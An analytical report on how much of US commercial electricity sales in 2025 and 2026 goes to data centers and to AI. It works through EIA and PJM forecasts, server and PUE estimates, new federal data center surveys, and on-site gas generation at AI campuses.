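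PJM lowered its summer peak forecast by about 4 GW for 2027 and 4.4 GW for 2028, Utility Dive reported. Behr (2026), in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*, attributes the cut to a closer analysis of which AI data center projects are likely to need electricity. Weaker forecasts for the economy and electric vehicles also contributed.

According to the American Public Power Association, PJM lowered its summer 2026 peak forecast by 0.7% for large loads, 0.5% for the economy and 0.1% for electric vehicles. PJM's peak is about 156 GW, so the reduction for large loads was roughly 1.1 GW. If those loads had run around the clock, they would have used nearly 10 billion kWh a year, equal to almost a fifth of the commercial growth EIA forecasts for 2026.

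A delay can make the forecast wrong even when a project is certain to go ahead. A 1 GW data center due to open on 1 July 2026 would use 13.2 billion kWh by the end of 2027. A six-month delay would remove a third of that, including all of its use in 2026. EIA acknowledged in July 2025 that the timing of new sites was uncertain. Five months later, EIA cut its forecast of ERCOT's growth in 2026 from 15.7% to 9.6% in a single edition, as Utility Dive reported.

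PJM now plans to compare its data center forecasts with actual load and publish the results every May (Boyd 2026, *Load Adjustment Accuracy Report*). The utilities and electricity suppliers that submit the requests also provide the actual load figures.

### How AI demand enters the forecast

Operating AI data centers enter the STEO through the sales history, if the companies that sell them electricity report them as commercial customers. Planned data centers enter mainly through the PJM and ERCOT projections.

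EIA must also use other information, because data centers are growing outside those two grids. In January 2026, EIA named Georgia, which is in neither grid, as one of the states where data centers were raising commercial sales. In February, EIA raised its forecasts of electricity consumption in the Central and Midwest regions because it expected more data centers there. It did not name its source, which could be utilities, other grid operators or its analysts' own judgment.

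AI may also affect the forecast indirectly through the economic inputs. Spending on data centers and chips raises gross domestic product and some incomes, and higher incomes can raise the commercial forecast. This effect is probably small, and the figures EIA publishes are not enough to separate it from the effects of the rest of the economy.

None of the published inputs separates AI from other loads. ERCOT's large flexible loads include cryptocurrency mines, and Boyd notes that PJM's past forecasts of large loads may include more than data centers. *Data center electricity use on the rise* (OK Energy Today, 2026) reports that EIA's long-term outlook estimates that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, but that figure covers all servers, including those not used for AI.

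### The high-demand scenario

In March 2026, EIA tested what would happen if demand grew faster than it expected (*Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand*, 2026). The baseline was the February STEO, in which EIA forecast that total US electricity load would grow by 1.9% in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027. It forecast average annual growth from 2025 to 2027 of 10% in ERCOT and 3% in PJM.

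For regions with significant data center development, EIA raised the growth rates for both years by half. ERCOT's average rate becomes 15%, which puts its 2027 load about 32% above the 2025 level instead of 21%. PJM's average rate becomes 4.5%. Elsewhere, EIA added one percentage point to each year's growth. Oddly, this gives slow-growing regions a larger increase if they have few data centers. With baseline growth of 1%, growth would rise to 2% in a region with few data centers but only to 1.5% in a region with many.

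EIA assumed that power companies would not build more capacity than in the February forecast, because new plants take too long to plan and connect. Existing gas and coal plants therefore have to run more. EIA also assumed that the extra demand for gas would raise the price power plants pay for it by about $0.50 per million British thermal units.

| Change in generation from 2025 to 2027, billion kWh | February forecast | High-demand scenario | Difference |
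|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, United States | +29 | +123 | +94 |
| Natural gas, ERCOT only | +68 | +105 | +37 |
| Coal, United States | −68 | −37 | +31 |

The national differences for gas and coal add up to 125 billion kWh. If other sources generate the same amount in both cases, the country needs roughly that much more electricity in 2027, which is about 3% of the total and equivalent to a constant load of 14 GW. The January edition implied that commercial sales would grow by about 100 billion kWh between 2025 and 2027. If the extra demand came entirely from data centers in the commercial sector, that growth would more than double, even after subtracting losses on the power lines.

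Coal generation still falls in the scenario, but by much less. In PJM, the Midwest and the Southeast, coal supplies more than half of the additional generation because coal plants there have spare capacity.

The effect on wholesale prices, which utilities and other large buyers pay, is small in 2026 and varies widely by region in 2027. In ERCOT, the average 2027 price is $37 per megawatt-hour (79%) higher than in the February forecast, at about $84 instead of $47. The average increase at the other major trading hubs is $2.10, with increases of $2.60 in PJM, $3.00 in New York and New England, and $1.30 in California and the Southwest.

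Texas is so different because its grid has few connections to the rest of the country and can import little power when supplies are short. The highest prices come in late summer, when demand peaks and wind generation is usually at its lowest, so ERCOT has to run its most expensive plants. The actual increase might be smaller, since cryptocurrency mines and some other large customers can cut their use when prices spike.

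EIA did not publish a matching case for slower growth. One would have been useful by September, when EIA lowered its forecast of 2027 sales in the West South Central division by 4.7%, to 790 billion kWh. That month's edition noted a pause on new data center connections in Texas.

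## How much of commercial sales goes to data centers and to AI

Data centers probably accounted for 10% to 18% of commercial electricity sales in 2025. EIA expects those sales to grow by 54 billion kWh in 2026, and data centers probably account for 30 to 45 billion kWh of that growth. No agency has measured either figure, so researchers estimate them by adding up the electricity that computing equipment uses or by comparing states with many data centers to states with few. These estimates vary widely, and estimates of AI's share vary even more.

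### Estimates from computing equipment

In the 2026 edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook*, a yearly set of projections to 2050, EIA estimates that servers alone used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, as Utility Dive reported. Seven percent of 1,503 billion kWh is 105 billion kWh. Because EIA rounds the share, the figure could be anywhere from 98 to 113 billion kWh.

BIC Magazine's *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation*, a reprint of an EIA article on the 2025 edition, explains the method most clearly. EIA bases many of its assumptions on average energy use per square foot of commercial floor space, and much of that data comes from a survey of commercial buildings. It then assumes extra consumption for floor space that serves data centers, whether in a standalone building or a server room in a hospital or office block.

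EIA benchmarks the results to its published sector totals, including those in the STEO, so the outlook's total rests on the same sales data as the monthly forecast. The division among servers, lighting, cooling and other uses comes from the model, so the 7% is a modeled share rather than a metered one. If the model's figure for servers were too low, its figure for other uses would be too high, and the total would still match.

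In every scenario of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), servers use 7% of the electricity in commercial buildings in 2025. For 2050, the outlook projects a share of 22% to 33%, depending on the scenario. In the foreword, the agency's administrator describes the outlook as "alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions", a warning that matters most for later years such as 2050.

The year before, EIA had estimated that computing used 8% of commercial electricity in 2024, or about 116 billion kWh. The 8% is not comparable with the 7% for a year later because it also covers desktop computers, laptops and monitors in ordinary workplaces and comes from an older version of the model.

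Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research center, estimated that data centers used 176 billion kWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). That equals 12.5% of commercial sales that year, if sellers reported all of it as commercial. The lab estimated how many servers of each type were installed and how much power they drew, then added storage, network equipment, and the cooling and power supply for each kind of site. The estimate excludes cryptocurrency mining. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded largely by utilities, estimated that data centers used 4% of US electricity in the same year, or about 160 billion kWh.

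EIA's 105 billion kWh for servers and Berkeley's 176 billion for whole data centers are 71 billion apart. Cooling, storage and networking should explain at least part of that. An industry report cited by the Congressional Research Service attributes about 40% of a data center's electricity to servers, 10% to storage and network equipment, and 38% to 40% to cooling. On that split, servers use 80% of the electricity that goes to computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) covers the rest. It is the ratio of all the electricity a data center uses to the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a site with a PUE of 2 spends as much on cooling and other support as on computing. The conversion is:

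data center electricity = server electricity ÷ 0.8 × PUE

With 105 billion kWh for servers, computing equipment as a whole comes to 131 billion. The answer then depends on the PUE:

| Average PUE | Implied data center use in 2025, billion kWh | Annual growth from Berkeley's 2023 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 158 | −5% |
| 1.4 | 184 | +2% |
| 1.6 | 210 | +9% |
| 1.8 | 236 | +16% |
| 2.0 | 263 | +22% |

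A PUE of 1.34 would make the two estimates match exactly. But they are for different years, so a match would mean that data centers used no more electricity in 2025 than in 2023. That is hard to believe, because commercial sales rose by 95 billion kWh over those two years and EIA named data centers as a main cause. Annual growth above 15% would require an average PUE of about 1.8. The Congressional Research Service describes a PUE of 2 as typical of server rooms smaller than 150 square feet, but 74% of servers in 2023 were in very large data centers or in shared ones that rent out space, and the PUE of those data centers should be well below 1.8.

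EIA's figure for servers looks low compared with Berkeley's estimate, and part of the difference may come from coverage. EIA's 7% refers to the commercial sector, while Berkeley counted data centers in every sector, including those that electricity sellers report as industrial. If 20% of Berkeley's 176 billion kWh fell outside commercial sales, the commercial part would be 141 billion kWh in 2023, and growth to 184 billion in 2025 would be a believable 14% a year. Nobody has published the actual share, so this is only one way to reconcile the two estimates.

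Projections give another route to 2025. The Department of Energy expected data centers' share of US electricity to rise from 4.4% in 2023 to between 6.7% and 12% in 2028, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The Congressional Research Service summarizes such projections as a doubling or tripling of electricity use by 2028. At a constant growth rate, doubling in five years means 15% a year and tripling means 25%:

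| Billion kWh | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Increase in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use doubles by 2028 | 176 | 232 | 267 | 35 |
| Use triples by 2028 | 176 | 273 | 340 | 67 |

Sales data make the faster path doubtful. On that path, data centers' electricity use grows by 97 billion kWh between 2023 and 2025, slightly more than the whole increase in commercial sales. For that to happen, either total purchases by shops, schools, hospitals and offices stayed flat, or some of the data centers' growth was recorded outside commercial sales. Both are possible, and commercial sales did stay flat from 2016 to 2019. On the slower path, data centers account for 56 billion kWh, or 59% of the increase in commercial sales.

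The 10% to 18% range for 2025 comes from these figures. The low end is based on 184 billion kWh, minus a fifth for electricity outside commercial sales, and the high end is based on the full 273 billion kWh.

### Where sales grew

EIA reported in June 2024 that commercial electricity sales rose by 42 billion kWh, or 10%, from 2019 to 2023 in the ten states with the most growth. Sales in the other forty states fell by 28 billion kWh, or 3%. Utility Dive (2024) listed Virginia, Texas, South Carolina and Arizona among the states with the most growth. Pennsylvania, New York, Illinois and New Jersey had the largest declines.

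The percentages imply that commercial sales in the ten states were about 420 billion kWh in 2019. If those sales had fallen by 3%, as in the rest of the country, they would have been about 13 billion kWh lower in 2023 than in 2019, and 55 billion kWh lower than they actually were in 2023. That 55 billion kWh is a fair first estimate of the effect of whatever set the ten states apart, although data centers were not the only difference.

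EIA used preliminary data, and the final national figure for 2023 is 33 billion kWh higher. It has not published the ten-state comparison again, but the regional revisions limit how far the result could change. For the decline in the forty states to disappear, they would need to receive 28 billion of the 33 billion kWh. That is unlikely, because the division that includes Texas received 11 billion and North Dakota received more than 1 billion. A rough recalculation gives the ten states all of the revision in the West South Central and South Atlantic divisions and in North Dakota, and gives the forty states the rest:

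| Change in commercial sales, 2019 to 2023, billion kWh | Preliminary | Rough estimate with final data |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the most growth | +42 | +62 |
| Other forty states | −28 | −15 |
| United States | +14 | +47 |

This probably attributes too much to the ten states, since some states in those two divisions must be among the forty, but the contrast still holds after the revision. By the same comparison as before, the unusual growth is now about 69 billion kWh, or 17 billion a year.

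Texas, Arizona and South Carolina also gained residents quickly, and more residents need more shops, schools and clinics. EIA's explanation in 2024 included cryptocurrency operations as well as data centers. The comparison can also miss growth at data centers. Illinois and New Jersey both have large data center clusters, but their total commercial sales fell, so larger declines elsewhere in the state hide any growth at those sites.

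Virginia is the clearest case of data centers raising commercial sales. Commercial sales there rose by nearly 30 billion kWh between 2019 and 2025, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). Only Texas, a much larger state, had faster growth. Virginia's increase was 23% of the national increase and is equivalent to a constant load of 3.4 GW. The 2025 data are preliminary for both Virginia and the country.

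EIA attributes the growth largely to data centers, but also to electric vehicles and to the switch from fuels to electricity in buildings. It does not say how much each contributed. Electric vehicles can't account for much of the growth. An electric car uses roughly 3,500 kWh a year, so 300,000 cars that charged only at offices, shops and public stations would use about 1 billion kWh. Many owners charge mostly at home, which counts as residential sales.

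Peak demand provides a check, because a load that runs day and night should raise a region's peak by about as much as it raises the average. In the Dominion zone, the part of PJM that covers most of Virginia and some of North Carolina, the summer peak rose by about 4.5 GW (23%) between 2019 and 2025, to 23.9 GW. A constant 3.4 GW of new commercial load would explain roughly three-quarters of that increase.

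The winter peak rose much more, by 45% or 7.9 GW, between the winters of 2019–20 and 2025–26. Data centers use about as much power in January as in July, so they are unlikely to explain the extra growth in winter. Electric heating and differences in the weather are more likely causes. This supports EIA's point that buildings are using more electricity for reasons unrelated to computing, although some of those buildings are homes.

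Virginia is also a poor guide to the rest of the country. MeriTalk reported that EPRI estimated data centers could use up to half of the state's electricity by 2030, compared with at most 12% for the United States in 2028. PJM has already become less certain of such growth and now expects the Dominion zone's summer peak to grow by 5.4% a year over the next decade, down from 6.3% in its previous forecast.

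### The 54 billion kWh increase in 2026

Four calculations roughly estimate how much of the 2026 increase in commercial sales comes from data centers. All four use EIA's figures for those sales, 1,503 billion kWh in 2025 and a forecast 1,557 billion kWh in 2026. The first three estimate data centers' total electricity use, including electricity that sellers report as industrial or that sites generate themselves, so their low results assume that 20% of the growth in that use falls outside commercial sales. Their high results assume that none does.

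One calculation extends the past growth in servers' electricity use. In the high-demand case of its long-term outlook, EIA projects that servers will use 818 billion kWh in 2050, more than 16 times as much as in 2020, which implies about 51 billion kWh in 2020. Use grew from there to 105 billion kWh in 2025, an average of 15.5% a year, and another year at that rate would add 16 billion kWh. Including storage and network equipment raises the increase to 20 billion. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, which is reasonable because new data centers are more efficient than old server rooms, gives 24 to 29 billion kWh, or 20 billion at the low end after removing a fifth. The result is probably too low because a five-year average gives the years before the AI building boom as much weight as the years since.

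The projections for 2028 give 35 to 67 billion kWh, and 28 billion after the same deduction. The high result is more than the entire increase, so it could be right only if other commercial customers bought less in 2026 or if much of the growth fell outside commercial sales.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to account for about half of the growth in US power demand from 2025 to 2030, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). EIA expects total consumption to grow by 90 billion kWh in 2026. If the IEA's share holds for that year, data centers would add about 45 billion kWh. If a fifth of that falls outside commercial sales, data centers would add about 36 billion kWh to commercial sales.

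The last calculation works backward from commercial sales. If data centers used about 230 billion kWh in 2025, other commercial customers bought about 1,270 billion kWh. EIA expects employment to grow by 0.3% in 2026. If these other customers' purchases grew at the same rate, they would rise by 4 billion kWh.

The hot summer also raised sales. If these customers use 15% of their electricity for cooling and 5% for heating, and both vary in proportion to degree days, then EIA's figures for 2026, with 10.4% more cooling degree days and 7.6% fewer heating degree days, imply that weather added about 15 billion kWh. The summer may have added only about 4 billion, because commercial sales were already growing by 3.3% in the first half of the year, and growth at that rate through December would have added 50 billion kWh instead of 54 billion. Jobs and weather together therefore account for 8 to 19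 billion kWh of the increase, leaving 35 to 46 billion.

| Basis of the estimate | Data centers' part of the increase, billion kWh | Share of 54 billion kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Server growth from 2020 to 2025 continues | 20 to 29 | 37% to 54% |
| Data center use doubles or triples by 2028 | 28 to 67 | 52% to more than 100% |
| Half of the growth in total US consumption | 36 to 45 | 67% to 83% |
| Increase left after jobs and weather | 35 to 46 | 65% to 85% |

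The last row counts all unexplained growth as data center demand, so it also includes cryptocurrency mines, public car chargers and newly electrified buildings. That is a reason to set the low end somewhat below 35 billion kWh. A range of 30 to 45 billion kWh fits the evidence best. This is 56% to 83% of the increase, equivalent to 3.4 to 5.1 GW of constant load.

Some of these estimates depend on EIA's forecast, which includes grid operators' projections of data center demand. The increase left after accounting for jobs and weather therefore partly reflects what EIA assumed about data centers. If construction delays keep some data centers from opening, both the total increase and their share of it will be smaller. The estimate based on half of US growth would also shrink, because it starts from EIA's forecast of total consumption. The first two rows use longer-term growth rates, so their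 kWh figures would not change.

### AI, other computing and cryptocurrency

Estimates of AI's share are older and rougher than those for data centers. EPRI estimated in 2024 that AI used 10% to 20% of data center energy. Applying that range to Berkeley's estimate of 176 billion kWh for data centers in 2023 gives 18 to 35 billion kWh, or 1.3% to 2.5% of commercial sales.

AI has spread a great deal since then, so the same percentages are probably too low for 2025. If data centers used 232 billion kWh that year and AI's share had not changed, AI would have used 23 to 46 billion kWh. If AI had caused all of the growth in data center use since 2023, it would have used 74 to 91 billion. The full range, 23 to 91 billion kWh, is 1.5% to 6% of commercial sales. On the faster path, in which data centers used 273 billion kWh, the upper figure for AI would be 132 billion, or almost 9%.

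AI should account for a larger share of the growth in data center electricity use than of the total, because many older data centers run websites, databases and company software whose demand grows more slowly. The Congressional Research Service cites several industry reports that link new construction to demand for AI and related services. If AI accounted for three-quarters of data center growth in 2026, a share no survey supports, it would add 23 to 34 billion kWh, or 42% to 63% of the increase in commercial sales. If its share were one-fifth, the top of EPRI's range for 2024, it would add only 6 to 9 billion kWh.

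Counting chips could narrow the estimate of AI's share. AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once and draw more power than ordinary processors. The Congressional Research Service lists maximum ratings of 350 to 700 watts for advanced data center GPUs in early 2025, compared with 150 to 350 watts for one major manufacturer's ordinary processors. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large AI model for eight hours on a system with eight GPUs. The GPUs were 93% busy on average, and the system drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts.

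If such a system ran all year in a data center with a PUE of 1.2, it would use about 83,000 kWh. At that rate, 12,000 systems, with 96,000 GPUs in total, would use about 1 billion kWh. An AI increase of 23 to 34 billion kWh in 2026 would require 2.2 to 3.3 million additional GPUs of that kind, all running at nearly full power. Fewer would be needed if they were newer chips, which draw more power, and more would be needed if they were idle some of the time. Chip sales alone could not confirm such an increase, because some GPUs go abroad, some sit in warehouses until a building with power is available, and some do scientific or graphics work.

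Training a single model uses very little electricity compared with national sales. A May 2025 study estimated that training one large model took 50 million kWh, equal to 0.003% of commercial sales in 2025. It would take more than a thousand such training runs to use 54 billion kWh. Another report found that the power required for training could double each year, so later models may have used far more. Even so, AI can greatly affect commercial sales only through many training runs and the everyday use of finished models. That everyday use takes place in data centers that also do other work.

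EIA has begun to treat AI separately in its long-term model. In the main case of the 2025 edition, it made no extra assumptions about AI growth. It said the sales data already included AI and cryptocurrency mining because those data cover all commercial activity. A year later, in the high-demand case, it assumed that the number of installed AI servers would grow exponentially through 2050. Its published estimate for 2025 still covers all servers together.

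Cryptocurrency mines need a separate estimate because they use specialized computers and Berkeley's total excludes them. Their electricity still counts toward commercial sales when sellers report it there. If mines bought 5 billion kWh more in 2026, the calculation that subtracts the effects of jobs and weather would wrongly attribute that amount to data centers. The problem is greatest in Texas, where ERCOT's large-load figures combine mines and data centers. Mines can also cut their purchases quickly when the price of bitcoin falls, even while data centers are growing.

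### EIA's data center surveys

Better estimates will require information from the data centers themselves. EIA tried to collect it in a pilot study that it reported in 2021, but only nine of the 50 facilities it contacted responded, according to the Congressional Research Service.

On 25 March 2026, EIA started three more voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. It identified 196 companies with data centers in these places and planned to ask each about at least one site, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in the Northern Virginia and DC area (EIA 2026).

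The same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, asking for mandatory annual reporting by data centers and other large loads. The reports would cover each site's hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices it paid, and the cost of any grid upgrades it required. The senators also asked for the electricity use of AI servers compared with that of general cloud computing, a breakdown that current estimates lack. They argued that a 1974 law on major energy users already gave EIA the authority to demand such data, and they recommended that EIA publish it.

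Abbey replied by letter on 9 April that EIA would run a second group of pilots in at least three more states before developing a mandatory national survey. EIA expected to complete both groups by 30 September. The pilot questions covered annual electricity consumption, types of data center, PUE, servers, cooling and on-site generation, though each respondent would see only some of them. EIA did not commit to collecting hourly consumption or to separating AI from cloud computing. It also warned that the pilot results would not be official statistics.

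EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking almost nine hours to prepare. The first survey, planned for 2027, would collect data for 2026, the year of the current forecast. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval.

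According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the survey's definition of a data center includes separate buildings and clearly marked-off areas that house servers, storage and network equipment, along with their cooling and backup power. Campuses of several buildings that share power and cooling also have to report. The survey would therefore measure the cooling that EIA's 7% figure for servers excludes.

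The 1 MW threshold is low enough to include most of the electricity that data centers use. If the 1,400 responses covered 184 to 273 billion kWh, the range of estimates for 2025, the average respondent would have a constant load of 15 to 22 MW. Sites below the threshold are numerous, but each uses little electricity. They would mostly be server rooms in places such as hospitals and offices.

EIA did not say in its notice whether companies would have to respond. This matters because at the 2021 pilot's response rate of 18%, EIA would hear from only about 250 of the 1,400. The notice also doesn't list the survey questions, so it is unclear whether the survey would separate AI servers from others. Because a federal law protects the confidentiality of survey responses, EIA would publish only combined figures, though the senators' letter could be read as a request for more than that.

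The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act adds a second source of data by requiring EIA to include computing loads in Form EIA-861, the annual survey of electricity sellers. President Trump signed the act on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Edwards describes the provision as requiring utilities to report sales to data centers separately. EIA must revise the form first, so the change may come too late for the returns on 2026 sales, which are due on 30 April 2027.

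The seller data may not isolate AI either. The law covers both AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), and the data won't separate them if EIA gives them a single line on the form. The data would still replace much of the guesswork about how much electricity sellers deliver to large computing sites and how much of it they report as industrial. Comparing those sales with what data centers report on Form EIA-872 could also give an estimate of how much electricity the data centers generate for themselves.

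## Data center electricity that retail sales leave out

In EIA's November forecast for 2026, total electricity consumption is 4,306 billion kWh and retail sales are about 4,171 billion. The difference of about 135 billion kWh is direct use, though rounding in the published figures could move it a couple of billion either way. Electricity that a data center generates with its own gas turbines counts as direct use, so it is not included in the 1,557 billion kWh of commercial sales.

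Factories have traditionally accounted for most direct use. According to EIA's *Industrial facilities get most of their electricity from the grid* (2014), industrial companies usually built on-site plants to meet their own needs for both electricity and heat. In the April 2025 STEO, EIA put 2024 generation at 137 billion kWh for industrial plants and 16 billion kWh for commercial plants. Direct use was less than the combined total, mainly because some sites sell surplus electricity to the grid.

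The AI data center boom has not visibly raised direct use so far. EIA's *Sales and Direct Use of Electricity to Ultimate Customers* shows direct use falling from 144 billion kWh in 2018 to 135 billion kWh in 2024, while commercial sales rose by 69 billion kWh.

### From generation to sales

News reports often quote a different figure from the November edition, "almost 4,390 billion" kWh of generation in 2026. That figure covers only the electric power sector, which EIA's *Section 6. Electricity* defines as utilities and independent power producers whose main business is selling electricity, or electricity and heat, to the public. Plants that mainly serve their own factory or commercial site generate the other 150 billion kWh or so of the 4,539 billion total.

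| Billion kWh, 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Generation by the electric power sector | almost 4,390 |
| Generation by industrial and commercial sites | about 150 |
| **Total generation** | **4,539** |
| Plus net imports | about 13 |
| Minus losses and unaccounted-for electricity | about 246 |
| **Total consumption** | **4,306** |
| Minus direct use | about 135 |
| **Retail sales** | **about 4,171** |

The import figure comes from EIA's April 2025 forecast for 2026, so it is approximate. The 246 billion kWh is the amount needed to balance the two sides. It equals 5.6% of supply after subtracting direct use, slightly more than the average loss of about 5% that EIA reports for 2018 to 2022. Mismatched reporting periods and estimation error could explain the difference.

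Consumption includes electricity from factories' own power plants, but the 4,390 billion kWh does not. Subtracting consumption from that figure therefore gives losses of only 84 billion kWh, or about 2%, which is far too low.

This balance excludes small solar systems. EIA's generation total covers only plants of at least 1 MW, and the agency estimates output from smaller systems separately. If a data center owns a few hundred kilowatts of rooftop panels, the electricity it uses from them appears in neither total generation nor total consumption, but the amount is tiny compared with the data center's demand.

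### Three ways to supply a data center

When a data center buys electricity from a utility or power marketer, EIA counts it as a retail sale, normally in the commercial sector. Because some power is lost on the grid, plants must generate on average about 1.05 billion kWh for every billion the data center buys. EIA notes that many changes in commercial and industrial sales since 2023 result from "improved reporting practices for data center and cryptocurrency mining operations". Some of the recorded growth since then is therefore electricity that EIA had previously missed or placed in another sector, though the agency does not say how much.

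When a data center owns and runs gas turbines, the electricity it uses from them counts as direct use instead of a retail sale. The turbines' output is counted in commercial-sector generation, outside the 4,390 billion kWh, and has no grid losses. Any electricity the site buys from a utility is still a commercial sale.

In the third arrangement, a data center connects directly to a power plant that another company owns. How EIA counts this electricity is less certain. According to EIA's notes, independent generators' direct sales to final customers belong with those of "full-service providers", the companies that sell electricity and delivery together. The electricity would then be a commercial sale even though it never crossed a utility's lines. But if EIA has no information on the revenue, the electricity counts as direct use, so two data centers with identical connections could be classified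 differently.

| Source of the electricity | In commercial sales? | In direct use? | Where EIA counts the generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility or marketer | Yes | No | Mostly the electric power sector |
| The data center's own turbines | No | Yes | Commercial sector |
| Another company's plant, revenue reported | Yes | No | Depends on the plant's main business |
| Another company's plant, revenue unavailable | No | Yes | Depends on the plant's main business |

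EIA's definition of direct use has changed. Suppose a factory with a large generator sells power to an unrelated data center next door. In a 2004 edition of the STEO, EIA included such sales in direct use. The definition in EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* would have excluded them, because it covered only electricity used by the company that produced it or by an affiliate. Today, the classification depends on the revenue information.

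Ownership can be hard to determine at AI sites. A developer might set up a subsidiary that owns the turbines and charges the data center for power. That power would clearly be direct use under the 2011 definition, but it could be a sale under the current one if the subsidiary reports the revenue. Leased power can also be hard to classify. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have leased more than 10 GW of planned on-site power. If the rent covers electricity, there may be no separate revenue to report, which would suggest that the power is direct use.

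### Running plants and announced plants

Cleanview, a research firm run by Michael Thomas, tracks "behind-the-meter" power plants, whose electricity reaches a customer without passing through the utility's meter. The firm uses permits, company filings and satellite images, and its counts are the most detailed evidence available about on-site power at data centers.

Developers use these plants mainly because a grid connection can take years. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At constant full load, that is $1.14 to $1.37 per kWh, eight to ten times the average commercial electricity price of about 14 cents for 2026 in EIA's August forecast. A developer can therefore afford quite inefficient turbines if they let the data center open sooner.

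In mid-2026, Cleanview counted 59 data centers with plans for about 90 GW of on-site capacity. Only about 2 GW was running, at four sites, and about 1.1 GW more was under construction. The largest running plants were at Colossus 1 and 2, which are data centers near Memphis owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

| Site | On-site capacity | Status in mid-2026, or August for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis | 1,498 MW | Running |
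| Vantage Data Centers, Virginia | Eight gas turbines | Running since September 2025 |
| Meta and EdgeConneX, two sites near Columbus, Ohio | 736 MW combined | Under construction |
| Nebius, New Jersey, for Microsoft | 400 MW | Waiting for an air permit |
| OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site, New Mexico | 2,450 MW | Delayed after the state blocked a gas pipeline |
| Plant for Amazon data centers, Texas | 7,500 MW | Announced |

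Vantage's Virginia site is the simplest example of direct use. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the local utility told Vantage a connection would take many years, so the company brought in its own turbines, which supplied all the site's electricity as of June. The same article shows that an announced plant can be far from operating. Fermi America's website said its Project Matador was under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work for months, and the company had no tenant to help it raise money.

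Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reported on the Amazon plant and put planned capacity at 97 GW in August. By October the total had passed 115 GW. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), citing Cleanview, reported in late November that 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction.

The 4.9 GW is much higher than the about 3 GW that Cleanview expected in June to be running by the end of the year. Construction may have sped up, but the later count may also be broader, since it covers more than 100 gas plants and the earlier one covered 59 data centers. The 4.9 GW is therefore a less reliable basis for an estimate than the 2 GW, which Cleanview traced to four sites.

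Announced capacity is almost useless for estimating current electricity use. If all 115 GW ran constantly, it would generate about 1,007 billion kWh a year, nearly two-thirds of all commercial sales. But many of these plants may never open, some because of local opposition or doubts about reliability. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) also notes that only some of the planned campuses are meant to rely mostly on their own power.

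### How much electricity is missing

The xAI sites show how to convert capacity into missing sales. If their turbines ran at full output all year, they would generate:

1,498 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 13.1 billion kWh

Actual output must be lower, because gas plants are typically offline for a third or more of the year, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The xAI turbines would generate 8.7 billion kWh at two-thirds of full output and 6.6 billion at half. Half may be more accurate, because a site that relies on its own power needs spare turbines for when others are out of service.

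If xAI bought 8.7 billion kWh from a utility instead, commercial sales in 2026 would be 0.6% higher. That increase is about four-fifths of the 11 billion kWh by which EIA expects commercial sales to exceed residential sales. The estimate also assumes that the mid-2026 capacity was in place all year, although xAI was still adding turbines.

The average running capacity for all data centers in 2026 was probably 2 to 3 GW. The low end matches Cleanview's mid-year count, and the high end allows for rapid growth in the second half.

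| Average running capacity in 2026 | Output at half of capacity | Output at two-thirds of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 8.8 billion kWh | 11.7 billion kWh |
| 3 GW | 13.1 billion kWh | 17.5 billion kWh |

Commercial sales therefore probably leave out 9 to 18 billion kWh of data center electricity in 2026, or 0.6% to 1.1% of forecast commercial sales. This estimate counts only electricity generated on site and excludes sales to data centers that sellers report as industrial. The amount would be smaller if some of the on-site plants belong to companies that report their output as retail sales.

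The omission has a larger effect on growth. Developers built the four sites in the 18 months to June 2026. If capacity rose evenly from almost nothing to 2 GW over that time, it averaged about 0.7 GW in 2025 and generated 3 to 4 billion kWh. The increase in 2026 would then be 6 to 14 billion kWh, which commercial sales don't include, on top of the 30 to 45 billion that data centers probably add to those sales.

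Total consumption should include the electricity that data centers generate on site, but EIA's forecast may not. The forecast implies 135 billion kWh of direct use in 2026, the same as the final figure for 2024, when data centers had very little on-site generation. The 9 to 18 billion kWh from data centers should have raised direct use unless factories generated much less for themselves. Industrial direct use may well have fallen a little, but it has declined only slowly since 2018, and a fall large enough to offset the new turbines' output would break from that trend. EIA may be counting some of this output as retail sales, or its power plant surveys may not yet include all the plants. Truck-mounted turbines can arrive within months, so the surveys could easily be late to include them.

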